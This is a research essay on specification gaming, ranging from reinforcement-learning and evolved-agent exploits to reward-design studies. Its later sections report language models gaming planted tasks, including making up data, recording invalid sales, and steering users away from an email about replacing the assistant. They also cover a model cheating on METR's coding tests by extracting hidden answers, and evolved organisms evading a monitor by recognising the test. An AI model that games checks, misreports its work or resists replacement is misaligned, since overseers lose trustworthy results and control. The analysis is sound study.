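A simplified race makes it possible to calculate how much the finish would have to be worth. Suppose that a boat gets 10 points for a target every 20 steps, whether it races or circles. The racing boat finishes at step 200, collects a bonus b and earns nothing more. The circling boat carries on for ever. Both have hit ten targets by step 200, so only what follows matters. If a reward n steps away counts for γⁿ of its face value, the circling boat's remaining targets are worth

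10 × (γ²⁰ + γ⁴⁰ + γ⁶⁰ + …) = 10γ²⁰ / (1 − γ²⁰).

When γ is 0.99, this comes to 44.9, so finishing beats circling only if b is larger than that. If the course has no targets and the racing boat earns only the bonus, b must also make up for 200 steps without points, and the threshold rises to 335.

| Discount γ | Bonus needed if the racing boat hits targets on the way | Bonus needed if it hits none |
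|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.4 | About 2 billion |
| 0.99 | 44.9 | 335 |
| 0.999 | 495 | 604 |

Patience has two opposite effects in this race. A patient agent values endless laps highly, so only a large finishing bonus will draw it away from them. An impatient agent hardly values a finish 200 steps away, so without targets along the course, only an enormous bonus will get it there. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, shortsighted agents lost less of the true reward, but those were random problems, and the result may not carry over to tasks with a single distant prize.

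The thresholds determine which policy earns more, but an agent may not learn the better one. With γ = 0.99, targets on the course and a bonus of 60, racing is worth 46.9 from the start and circling 44.9, so a perfect optimizer would race. An untrained agent gets no information about the bonus until it first finishes the course. If it has a one-in-five chance of completing each of the ten stretches by accident, it will hit the first target in about one attempt in five and finish about once in ten million attempts. Long before that, it will have learned to circle. Discounted to the starting line, the bonus is also worth only 8.0, less than the 8.2 for the first target.

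In CoastRunners, the loop was easy to reach and, according to OpenAI, scored higher than anyone could by completing the course normally. More training on the same score therefore would not have rewarded a return to the race. OpenAI suggests that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling, or that the agent could have started by imitating people, nearly all of whom try to finish.

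The circling bicycle came from work by Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their simulated cyclist had to learn to balance and to ride to a goal at the same time. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. If the goal is far off, a lap with a radius of 20 metres brings the bicycle about 40 metres closer on one side and takes it 40 metres further away on the other. The reward counted only progress, so the cyclist was paid for the first half of each lap and lost nothing on the second. (*Specification Gaming Examples* has it circling the goal, which would mean that it had at least made the journey.)

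Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) offer another explanation of such behaviour. If the designer adds a reward for balancing, the balancing points can outweigh the reward for arriving, and an agent may keep circling because turning towards the goal risks a fall. The slides give a similar explanation for the football-playing robot, whose accumulated reward for touching the ball outweighs the reward for scoring a goal.

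One of the two exploits in the Atari game *Q\*bert* was also a loop. The agent lured an enemy into jumping off the platform with it, earned points for the kill and repeated this without completing the first level. According to Lehman and colleagues, a bug kept the game from counting the agent's own fall as a lost life.

### Extra rewards that cancel out

The remedy that Andrew Ng and colleagues published in 1999 removes the gain from such loops. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on their paper, illustrates the problem with four positions in a row. An agent loses 1 point for every step and earns 100 for moving from the last position to the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step to the right. A step to the right now earns 2 points and a step to the left loses 1, so an agent that goes back and forth gains a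 point on every round trip and has no reason to reach the goal.

Now let the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and let the extra reward be the change in potential. A step to the right still earns 2, but a step to the left loses 4, so a round trip loses 2, the same as before the designer added the extra reward.

The same cancellation works for a loop of any shape. Recall that a move from state s to state s′ earns the extra reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the potential. If γ is 1 and the agent goes from A to B to C and back to A, the extra rewards are

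(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) + (Φ(C) − Φ(B)) + (Φ(A) − Φ(C)) = 0.

Each potential is added once and subtracted once. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) relates this to conservative fields in physics, such as gravity. Hikers who return to their starting point have climbed as far as they have descended, whatever route they took.

With γ below 1 the terms no longer cancel within a single loop, but they do over the agent's whole future. The first move contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second, one step later, contributes γ × (γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)), and its second part wipes out the γΦ(s₁) from the first. This continues for ever, the leftover term shrinks to nothing, and the total is −Φ(s₀). Therefore

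shaped value of an action in state s = original value − Φ(s).

The amount subtracted depends on the agent's state, not its action. If braking was 5 points better than accelerating before shaping, it is still 5 points better afterwards. All optimal policies stay optimal, and Klassen adds that nearly optimal ones stay nearly optimal.

Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, writes that no cycle yields a net benefit from this kind of shaping. That claim needs some care when γ is below 1, because potentials are often negative. Ng and colleagues, for example, based the potential in one experiment on minus the distance to the goal. Suppose that γ is 0.99 and an agent stands still at a potential of −10. It collects 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 extra points per step. This gives it no advantage, because 0.1 points per step for ever has a discounted total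 of 10, and an agent that moves straight to a goal with a potential of 0 gets the same 10 points at once.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, also proved a converse. Extra rewards that are not potential-based may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows something more about the environment. They traced several well-known failures of reward shaping to rewards that lacked this form. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit an earlier version of part of the mathematics to Porteus in 1975.

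Potential-based shaping is guaranteed not to change which policy is best, but this guarantee covers only the rewards that a designer adds to the original score. In CoastRunners, circling was the best policy by the original score, so adding potential-based shaping would have left it the best policy.

Potential-based shaping also doesn't guarantee that the agent will find the intended solution quickly. Wiewiora proved that, for a common family of learning methods, it has the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates of each state's value. If those estimates are too low, the time needed to find a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In predictable environments, optimistic estimates avoid this. The ideal potential would be the true value of each state under the best policy, which makes learning easy, but a designer who knew those values would already have solved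 the task. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that the method sped up a humanoid robot's learning only marginally, though results depended much less on the size of the extra rewards.

### Simple cues

Loops are attractive because of the reward they give. Learning systems can also favour the simpler of two solutions, even when both give the same reward. Researchers call this tendency *simplicity bias*. When a system relies on a simple cue that works in training but fails elsewhere, they call it *shortcut learning*.

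An early example comes from Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune, who were studying how a network can learn something new without losing what it already knows. Their networks had to tell food from poison. The researchers randomly changed which objects were edible in every generation, so evolution could not build the answers into the networks, and each network had to learn them during its lifetime from rewards and punishments. But because food and poison alternated, a network could reverse its last answer instead of learning which objects were edible.

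This trick was simpler than learning and probably more accurate. Suppose a network sees four objects five times each and finds out after every showing whether it was right. A perfect learner must guess the first time it sees each object, so it averages two mistakes. A network that relies on the alternation has to guess only once, at the start, so it averages half a mistake. We therefore can't tell from this case how much a preference for simplicity contributed, because selection for accuracy alone would have favoured the same trick. When the researchers put the objects in random order, the problem disappeared.

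Langosco and colleagues' coin game separates the two explanations better. Going right and going for the coin earned the same reward in training, so a higher score can't explain why the agent learned the simpler habit of going right.

What counts as simple depends on the system's input. The spreadsheet includes an evolved image classifier that used differences in timing to infer the labels of pictures from where they were stored on the hard drive. The source is a comment on an internet forum, so the details are uncertain. A person can easily tell what a picture shows by looking at it, but for a program that can measure delays, a difference in timing may be much easier to use than a pattern of thousands of pixels. Designers who check an objective for easy shortcuts tend to look for ones that would be easy for them.

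### Exploits that took a long search

Some exploits were hard to reach. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) tested a basic evolutionary method from the 1970s on eight Atari games. In each round, the method makes 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network with about 1.7 million parameters, plays one game with each, and takes a weighted average of the best 50 as the next network. The researchers ran it three times on each game and played 30 test games with every final network.

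Their results for *Q\*bert* show how rarely the search found the bug that made the platforms blink and the points pour in:

| Method | Average scores after 1 hour | Average scores after 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Basic evolutionary method | 8,000; 6,625; 5,850 | 263,242; 16,673; 5,137 |
| OpenAI's evolutionary method | 8,275; 1,400; 1,250 | 12,775; 5,075; 4,300 |

Only one average in the table is high enough to include games with the million-point bug. No network had found the bug after one hour, and one run in six had found it after five hours. These times assume 800 processors working in parallel. The network that found the bug used it unreliably. Its scores had a standard deviation of 433,050, which fits a split of about eight games near a million points and 22 ordinary ones. Each test game began with up to 30 idle moves, which may have been enough to disrupt the sequence of moves that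 triggers the bug.

Human players had not found the bug either. Lehman and colleagues report that the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of it even after decades of play. The exploit yielded about 40 times the previous record score, but it was hard to reach because the agent had to complete the level in a particular order before it saw any sign of the reward.

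Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, is a more doubtful example. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists an agent that pursued forward speed until it spun and caused an overflow in the simulator. The agent comes from *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Rajan and colleagues, 2021), and it builds a model of its environment to help it choose its actions. Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* that such agents are more sensitive than others to their settings, such as how far ahead they plan. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a second optimizer to search for good settings, and found that it did significantly better than human experts.

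The spreadsheet doesn't record whether agents with ordinary settings also found the overflow, so the case at most suggests that this heavy tuning was needed to reach it. Feldt's brake programs, by contrast, reached their overflow almost at once.

Another method easily produced a less spectacular failure in the same runner. *Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2020) notes that Half-Cheetah tends to turn upside down as it speeds up. The researchers gave more weight to a penalty for tilting and stopped each run once the body had tipped by more than 90 degrees. Their planner could then solve the task.

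When Charles Ofria closed off an easy exploit, his digital organisms evolved a harder one. He wanted to keep them from evolving to reproduce faster, so he tested every mutant in a separate environment and removed any that reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates stayed level at first but then began to rise, because the organisms had evolved to recognize the test by its unchanging inputs and to stop reproducing while it lasted. Ofria then varied the inputs, and the organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their reproduction, but only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could reproduce faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates down each line of descent and removing any organism that reproduced faster than its ancestors.

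The collections probably underrepresent cases like these. They include an exploit only if some search has reached it, and they leave out tasks in which the intended solution was the easy one. Lehman and colleagues' remark that exploits are often simpler may well be right about the exploits researchers have seen, but we would expect those to be simple.

### Easy for which search?

How easy an exploit is to reach depends on the scoring, the environment and the search. Sims's creatures benefited from falling because fitness was based on speed, trials lasted ten seconds and the search could add height one block at a time. Changing any of these could have made walking the easier solution. The food and poison networks lost their shortcut when the order of the objects changed, even though the scoring stayed the same. In *Q\*bert*, only one of six runs found the bug, although all six used the same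 game and score.

A fault in the environment can also make the intended solution harder to reach. In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target. The search suddenly took five times as long because a change to the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor. The networks still reached the target by turning the arm's elbow slowly away from it and then whipping the elbow back, which swung the whole robot round. This movement had presumably been possible all along, but the networks could reach the target without it while the motor worked.

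This complicates the claim that stronger optimizers will game more. A longer or better search can find difficult exploits, as in *Q\*bert*, but it can also find an intended solution that scores higher than an easy exploit. With a bonus of 60, a boat that explored enough to finish the race would stop circling, whereas with a bonus of 40 it would return to the lagoon no matter how often it had finished.

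## Does gaming reveal something about optimizers or about the people who write objectives?

William Punch's search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms put all the atoms at the same point in space. Lehman and colleagues report that the physicists working with Punch asked why his algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and his team replied, "Why did your physics model not catch that edge condition?" The physicists blamed the optimizer, but their own energy model supplied the fitness function, so Punch's team blamed the objective.

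Krakovna and colleagues agree with Punch, writing that gaming comes from a misspecified task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) objects to the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" on the grounds that they unfairly blame an agent that has correctly optimized a flawed objective. If they are right, the classical cases show human mistakes, and better designers would make fewer of them.

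A defender of the general thesis can accept all this and still deny that better designers would solve the problem. Perhaps nobody can write a complete objective for a complex task. If so, an optimizer that pursues the objective as written would keep finding gaps, however careful the designer was.

### Thirty people and four numbers

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people design a reward. More than half were doctoral students, and all had used reinforcement learning in research or studied it in depth. The reward was for an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had 200 steps and was supposed to spend as few of them hungry as possible. It was hungry unless it had just eaten, it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty.

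Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward. The reward was four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A correct reward was easy to write. It gave 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97% of participants added extra rewards or penalties, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout of the grid.

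One participant gave the agent −0.05 points for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and 1 for being neither. When the food and water are in opposite corners, the agent earns the most points by staying at the water and never eating, even though the reward looks sensible. The walk to the food can take nine steps, and on about 61% of those trips the agent gets thirsty before it arrives and gains nothing. If it arrives without getting thirsty, it can eat for about ten steps and gain an extra half point on each, but it then loses about as much on the thirsty walk back. The agent that stays by the water collects about half a point per step and scores zero on the real task, much as the boat in the lagoon collected points without finishing the race.

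Booth and colleagues also recorded what participants said as they worked. To choose their numbers, 83% ranked the states from best to worst, while only 30% remarked that rewards add up over time. Ranking states without considering how rewards add up is a specific error that a course could teach people to avoid, so the study is good evidence that designers are at fault. It is weaker evidence about how often they would err in ordinary work, because participants could win a bonus for a high total score across training, which gave them a reason to add rewards that might speed up learning. The task also had a perfect one-line objective, so the study can't show what people do when no such objective exists.

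### Rewards for driving

Driving is much harder to specify. Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers on training simulated or real cars with reinforcement learning. They included every such paper they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus a few from elsewhere. Unlike the compilers of the gaming lists, they did not select papers because something had gone wrong.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" examines ten papers on reinforcement learning for driving in detail. For nine of them, it could compare the score of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the score of a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed a higher score than the parked one.

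For example, suppose a car earns points in proportion to the distance it covers, up to 100 for the whole route, and loses 40 for a crash. Crashing halfway then scores 50 − 40 = 10, while staying parked scores 0. A penalty of 150 would make crashing score worse than parking, but a car that crashed once for every successful trip would still do as well as a parked one. The penalty would have to be about 100,000 for driving to beat parking only when there is less than one crash per 1,000 successful trips.

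Knox and colleagues calculated such break-even points for all nine rewards. None required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American, and the strictest would have accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes as their rough estimate for such a driver. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

The gaming lists can't provide a figure like seven out of nine, because that figure counts flaws in objectives that researchers wrote for their own purposes. The sample is small, so the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 97%. The figure also measures how often objectives are flawed, not how often they are gamed. In the made-up example with a penalty of 40, a car that always arrives earns 100 points, so a perfect driver has no reason to crash. The flaw matters most for a bad driver, who earns more by setting off than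 by staying parked. Greater skill would make this objective safer, unless taking risks also earned points, for instance by saving time.

The designers may have had a good reason to set the penalties low. An agent that has not yet learned to drive crashes constantly, and a realistic penalty could teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves. They also report no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in how the trained cars behaved, perhaps because researchers had already removed them. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This process tests the reward only against the optimizer used to tune it. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train for longer once they have settled on a reward, and the car could then learn to exploit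 a loophole that it never found in the test runs.

### Incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the best argument that the problem has a deeper cause than careless design. It compares a reward function to a contract. A *complete contingent contract* would specify what someone receives for every action in every situation, and economists and legal scholars have long regarded such contracts as impossible in most cases. Even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

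Contracts have gaps for several reasons, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a parallel for most of them in reward design:

- People can't foresee every situation, so a reward may omit a harmful side effect.
- Drafting takes effort, and so does engineering.
- A court can't enforce a term that it can't verify, and a designer can't reward something that no known method can measure or teach.
- The parties may expect to renegotiate, just as a designer may expect to revise a reward after seeing what it produces.

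They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They accept that some are plain mistakes but think those are the less interesting cases. Driving is an example that supports their view. Knox and colleagues write that a driving objective might have to include progress, travel time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. The right weights could differ between manufacturers and regions. A designer could avoid the error about crashing and staying parked and still fail to complete this list.

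However, incomplete contracts usually work. Most people who order peas get edible ones, because law and custom supply terms that nobody wrote down, and the seller knows roughly what those terms are. A gap does harm when the other party ignores everything outside the text. The comparison therefore suggests that gaming is partly due to the optimizer, which in the classical cases had no access to unwritten terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw a similar lesson and propose research on AI systems that can fill gaps as people do.

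They discuss a weak point in the comparison. A seller has their own interests, whereas a program has only the goal its designer gave it, so one might expect no conflict between program and designer. They reply that a conflict arises as soon as the written reward differs from what the designer values, because the program then acts on the reward while the designer acts on those values.

### How many patches does it take?

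If gaps in objectives are isolated mistakes, one or two repairs should usually end the gaming. If they come from a limit on what people can foresee, each repair should expose another gap. Lehman and colleagues' collection includes repair histories of both kinds.

In the video game NERO, robots exploited a bug to climb walls. The developers stopped this with a single fix, after which the robots learned to walk around the walls.

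In the carbon search, one repair was not enough. The physicists changed their model so that atoms could no longer occupy the same point, and Punch's team ran the search again. It found more arrangements with very low energy, and these broke another physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration, so nobody knows how many more repairs the model needed.

Charles Ofria's digital organisms evolved to evade his test for faster reproduction. Varying the test's inputs didn't fix this, because the test still relied on a brief sample of each organism's behaviour in a separate environment. A later repair worked. It tracked reproduction along each line of descent, which was much closer to what Ofria wanted to control.

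The number of repairs probably depends on how much of the objective remains unchecked. Climbing a wall in NERO required one particular bug. The energy model, by contrast, had been reliable for the arrangements physicists normally study, but the search could propose any arrangement. This explanation fits the three histories, but three anecdotes aren't enough to test it.

In other cases, it is harder to count how many fixes were needed. When Nick Cheney's simulated soft creatures vibrated across the floor, his team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator calculated time steps. The results became more realistic, but one of these changes might have been enough.

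### Treating the objective as evidence

Repairing an objective still leaves an optimizer that follows it literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) changes how the optimizer uses the objective, treating the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. The system infers which true objectives could have led a designer to write that reward for the situations the designer had in mind, and then plans cautiously in new ones.

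Suppose a designer writes a reward for a delivery robot and tests it in a park with paths and grass but no water. The reward has no term for water, so driving into water scores zero. The robot later reaches a pond, and a route through it would save time worth 5 points. A literal optimizer takes that route. A robot that uses inverse reward design has the same gap in its written reward, but it takes into account that the designer would have written the same reward whether driving into water should lose 0 points or 100, because the test park had no water. If it gives the two equal probability, the short cut is worth 5 − 50 = −45 points on average, so it goes round the pond.

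Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that their approximate methods can reduce side effects and reward hacking. These methods assume that the reward works in the situations it was written for. The results of Booth and colleagues partly support this assumption. In their study, 83% of participants wrote a reward that worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% wrote one that still worked when the two were in opposite corners. However, many of the classical exploits appeared in the environment the designers had chosen the objective for. OpenAI's boat found its lagoon on the course it was meant to race on, so a system that assumed the score worked there would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

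A related method helps designers find gaps in a reward before they use it. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) had a program choose the environments in which to test a reward. This led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or choosing ones that looked difficult. Some of the most useful tests looked easy. On a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, for example, the reward made a self-driving car crash. The experiments used a simulated designer, so they don't show how much real designers would benefit.

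### A gap and a search that reaches it

Gaming occurs only when the objective has a gap and the search finds it. The participant's reward for the hungry agent had a gap before anybody trained on it, but an agent that learned nothing would not have stayed by the water. Nor would an agent trained by a perfect search on the correct reward. On this *interaction view*, Punch's team and the physicists each described one of two necessary conditions. Krakovna and colleagues are right that the algorithm may have done its job without a flaw. But they also expect better algorithms to find exploits that poorer ones miss, so the algorithm still helps explain when gaming occurs.

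*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines the gap on its own. It compares methods in which language models write rewards for robots, train policies on them and revise the rewards. The study scored the policies with the benchmarks' human-written rewards. On walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, nine of 67 learned policies earned at least three quarters of the available reward. The robots flailed wildly, and both raters, who were also authors of the paper, judged all nine policies unnatural.

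To check whether reinforcement learning itself was responsible for the strange movements, the researchers also wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward as the learned policies. The benchmark's reward therefore had loopholes regardless of the algorithm used to maximize it. But exploiting them still required some search, since a person had to think of the handwritten policies, and training found loopholes without anyone pointing them out.

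### Can the credit be divided?

When two conditions are both necessary, it makes little sense to ask how much of a single case is due to each. A field's area depends on its length and width, so we can't divide it into square metres due to length and square metres due to width. But we can ask why one field is larger than another, and if both have the same width, the answer is length. Similarly, an experiment could show whether *differences* in gaming depend more on the objective or on the optimizer.

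It would have several people write objectives for the same task, then train optimizers of several kinds and strengths on every objective. Judges who didn't know which combination had produced a behaviour would decide whether it was gaming. The results might look like this, with invented percentages for the share of trained policies that game:

| | Weak search | Strong search |
|---|---|---|
| First-draft objective | 10% | 60% |
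| Revised objective | 0% | 10% |

Here, strengthening the search adds 50 percentage points of gaming with a first draft and only 10 with a revised objective. Revision removes 50 points under strong search and 10 under weak search. The effect of each factor therefore depends on the other. If the gaming rate under strong search were still 60% after revision, revision would be useless against a strong search, as the most pessimistic version of the general thesis predicts. If revision brought the rate to 0% under both searches, better objectives would be enough, at least for searches of that strength.

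The answer would also depend on which people and algorithms were included. If 30 beginners wrote objectives for two almost identical algorithms, most of the variation would come from the objectives, whereas all of it would come from the optimizers if a wide range of algorithms were given the same objective.

Existing studies contain parts of this experiment. Pan and colleagues varied both the proxy and the size of the network, but wrote the flawed proxies themselves. Liu and colleagues kept the proxy fixed and found that different optimization methods gave different worst-case results.

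Booth and colleagues come closest to answering this question. They trained agents on 5,196 rewards using different settings of one algorithm, and used four algorithms to train agents on 107 rewards written by their participants. The rankings of the rewards under different algorithms were almost unrelated. Correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. If some rewards were simply better than others, the rankings should have been roughly the same. With one reward, the algorithm DDQN kept its agent free of hunger for an average of about 232,000 steps over the course of training, compared with 107 for A2C.

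These are large interactions between objective and optimizer, but they concern success at the task, and an agent can fail at the task without gaming the objective. A2C's agent apparently never learned the task. An agent that wanders at random and one that settles by the water both stay hungry, but only the second has found an exploit.

Telling them apart requires watching what the agents do, and people don't always agree on what they see. In the study of robot rewards, the two raters' scores correlated at 0.83 on whether a robot had completed its task, but only at 0.54 on whether it had done so naturally. Behavior in the grid would be easier to judge, since an agent that never leaves the water is easy to recognize. Booth and colleagues have already used an almost perfect optimizer to find which submitted rewards had gaps. The next step would be to train ordinary learning algorithms on those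 rewards and count how many agents end up beside the water.

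## Does the pattern hold in optimizers that played no part in forming the thesis?

The general thesis was drawn from evolutionary search and reinforcement learning, mostly in games and simulators, so it naturally fits those cases. Suppose somebody studies the last ten winners of a horse race and notices that all ten started from odd-numbered stalls. Any ten winners will have something in common if we compare enough features, so we have to test the rule on new races rather than the ten that suggested it.

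Language models, organizations and living things all provide evidence from outside the original collections, but some of it is less independent of those collections than it looks. The best new evidence would also lack the features that might explain the classical cases even if the thesis were false, such as automatic scoring and quick trials that use few resources.

### Language models and planted exploits

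In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, including o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. They built eight settings, each with a way to score well by doing something the user or developer did not want.

| Setting | What counted as gaming |
|---|---|
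| Customer service | Leaving out the link to a rating page more often for angry customers than for friendly ones |
| Data entry | Making up an answer to a task whose file is empty |
| Email assistant | Telling the user to ignore an email about a replacement for the assistant more often than one about a replacement for a different tool |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Programming, easy problems | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong answer |
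| Programming, hard problems | The same |
| Multiple choice, answers | Picking a wrong answer that the grader is said to favour |
| Multiple choice, actions | Picking a misaligned action that earns a high reward |

In the customer service and email settings, a single omission doesn't prove gaming, so the researchers measured a difference in omission rates. For example, a model that left out the rating link for 30% of angry customers and 10% of friendly ones would have a gaming rate of 20%.

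Every model gamed at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 least often. Average rates were highest for the easy programming problems, the multiple-choice answers and the sales quota, so the behaviour is not confined to code.

As in *BAITBENCH*, the researchers planted an exploit in every setting, so the rates don't show how many ordinary tasks contain one. The tests also differ from the Lego case, where the arm flipped its brick because training on that same reward had reinforced the flip. The language models were not being trained during these tests. They responded to a description of a task and the method for checking it, and any optimization had happened earlier, on other tasks.

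A language model that invents a summary of a missing article might be imitating people, an explanation that could not apply to the arm. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which includes accounts of students bluffing and salespeople padding their figures, as well as published lists of specification gaming.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models in a way that helps to separate imitation from optimization. In each pair, developers had produced the second model by training the first one further, using reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The second model gamed more in all four pairs, with relative increases ranging from 32% to 170%. An increase of 170% would raise a gaming rate of 10% to 27%.

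Both models in a pair had learned from the same original text, so text about cheating can't by itself explain the difference between them. It may still have supplied the tricks, which reinforcement learning then made more common. Evolution had no such text to draw on when it found the exploit in which a circuit picks up radio waves.

Part of the increase may reflect greater competence, because some of the earlier models struggled to make any progress in the harder settings, such as data entry, and a model can't game a task it can't complete. The increase averaged 301% in the programming and data-entry settings and 43% in the others. All of these models had trained on mathematics and programming problems with automatic checks. They may have learned to exploit such checks and continued to do so in these settings, or training may have given them a general style of reasoning that leads to exploits.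 Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no access to the training of the leading commercial models.

Even so, this is some of the better evidence for the frequency version of the thesis. In all four pairs, more optimization went with more gaming, on tasks the models had not trained on.

Giving a finished model more time to reason had a weaker effect. All six models tested this way gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning as at any other level. If more reasoning simply meant a stronger search for points, the rate of gaming should have risen more steadily.

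Plain instructions often reduced gaming more than the general thesis implies. When the researchers told the models not to use the specific exploit in each setting, gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already gamed rarely. It fell almost to zero in the sales setting but much less in the programming settings. In the data-entry setting, permission to skip an impossible task cut gaming to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for all the others.

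These instructions left the scoring as flawed as before. A language model can take account of a stated intention, whereas Feldt's brake programs could not have followed an instruction to leave the overflow alone. The researchers point out that this remedy is limited, because somebody has to know about an exploit to forbid it by name.

### A test that was meant to measure ability

The most useful rate would come from tasks that people wrote for some other purpose. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, came closer to this in June 2026, when it tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It measures a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half of the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR works this out by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between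 a few minutes and a day.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software, and its estimate of Sol's ability depended on how it scored the cheating attempts.

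| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range of reliable measurement |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, but this ratio doesn't measure how often cheating occurred, because a few attempts at the longest tasks can change an estimate greatly. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of those tasks.

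Sol's results show that gaming can be common enough to spoil a measurement even when the tasks were not built as traps. They are less useful for estimating how common gaming is in general, since Sol stood out from other models and METR believes prompts and task wording also affect the rate. METR adds that future models that appear to misbehave much less may have learned to avoid detection, so even a falling rate would be hard to interpret. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

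Both sets of tests took place under conditions similar to those of the classical cases. Reinforcement learning produced many of those cases and helped produce these models too. Programs also did much of the scoring, and the models could often try again quickly.

### Weights, selection and prompts

Developers can raise a language model's score without training it, either by best-of-n selection or by repeatedly revising its standing instructions, the *prompt*. Prompt revision is the furthest of these methods from the classical cases because it changes a text that anyone can read. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares both methods with training, which changes the model's parameters, or *weights*.

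The paper offers arguments, some simple proofs and a numerical example, but no new experiments on language models. Its most informative real case comes from earlier work by the same author, Vansh Wahi. An automatic process was revising the prompt of a system that identified defects, and a second language model judged the system's explanations. One revision adopted vocabulary that the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. This is a clear exploit by a kind of optimizer missing from the original lists, but it is a single case and did not come from a controlled comparison.

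The numerical example shows why the method of optimization alone doesn't determine how bad the outcome will be. A model gives one of five answers, whose average true quality is 0.31 before any optimization. One flawed score overrates two rare, low-quality answers, and another overrates the most common answer, which is worthless. The table gives the average true quality after optimizing each score, using simple formulas to stand in for the three methods.

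| Method | Rare answers overrated: best point | Rare answers overrated: end point | Common answer overrated: end point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing weights | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selecting among up to 4,096 answers | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Revising the prompt | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Revising the prompt looks safe when the score is wrong for rare answers, because the formula for prompts has too little freedom to concentrate on them. Revising the prompt gives no protection when the score is wrong for an answer the model already gives half the time. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on which answers are scored wrongly.

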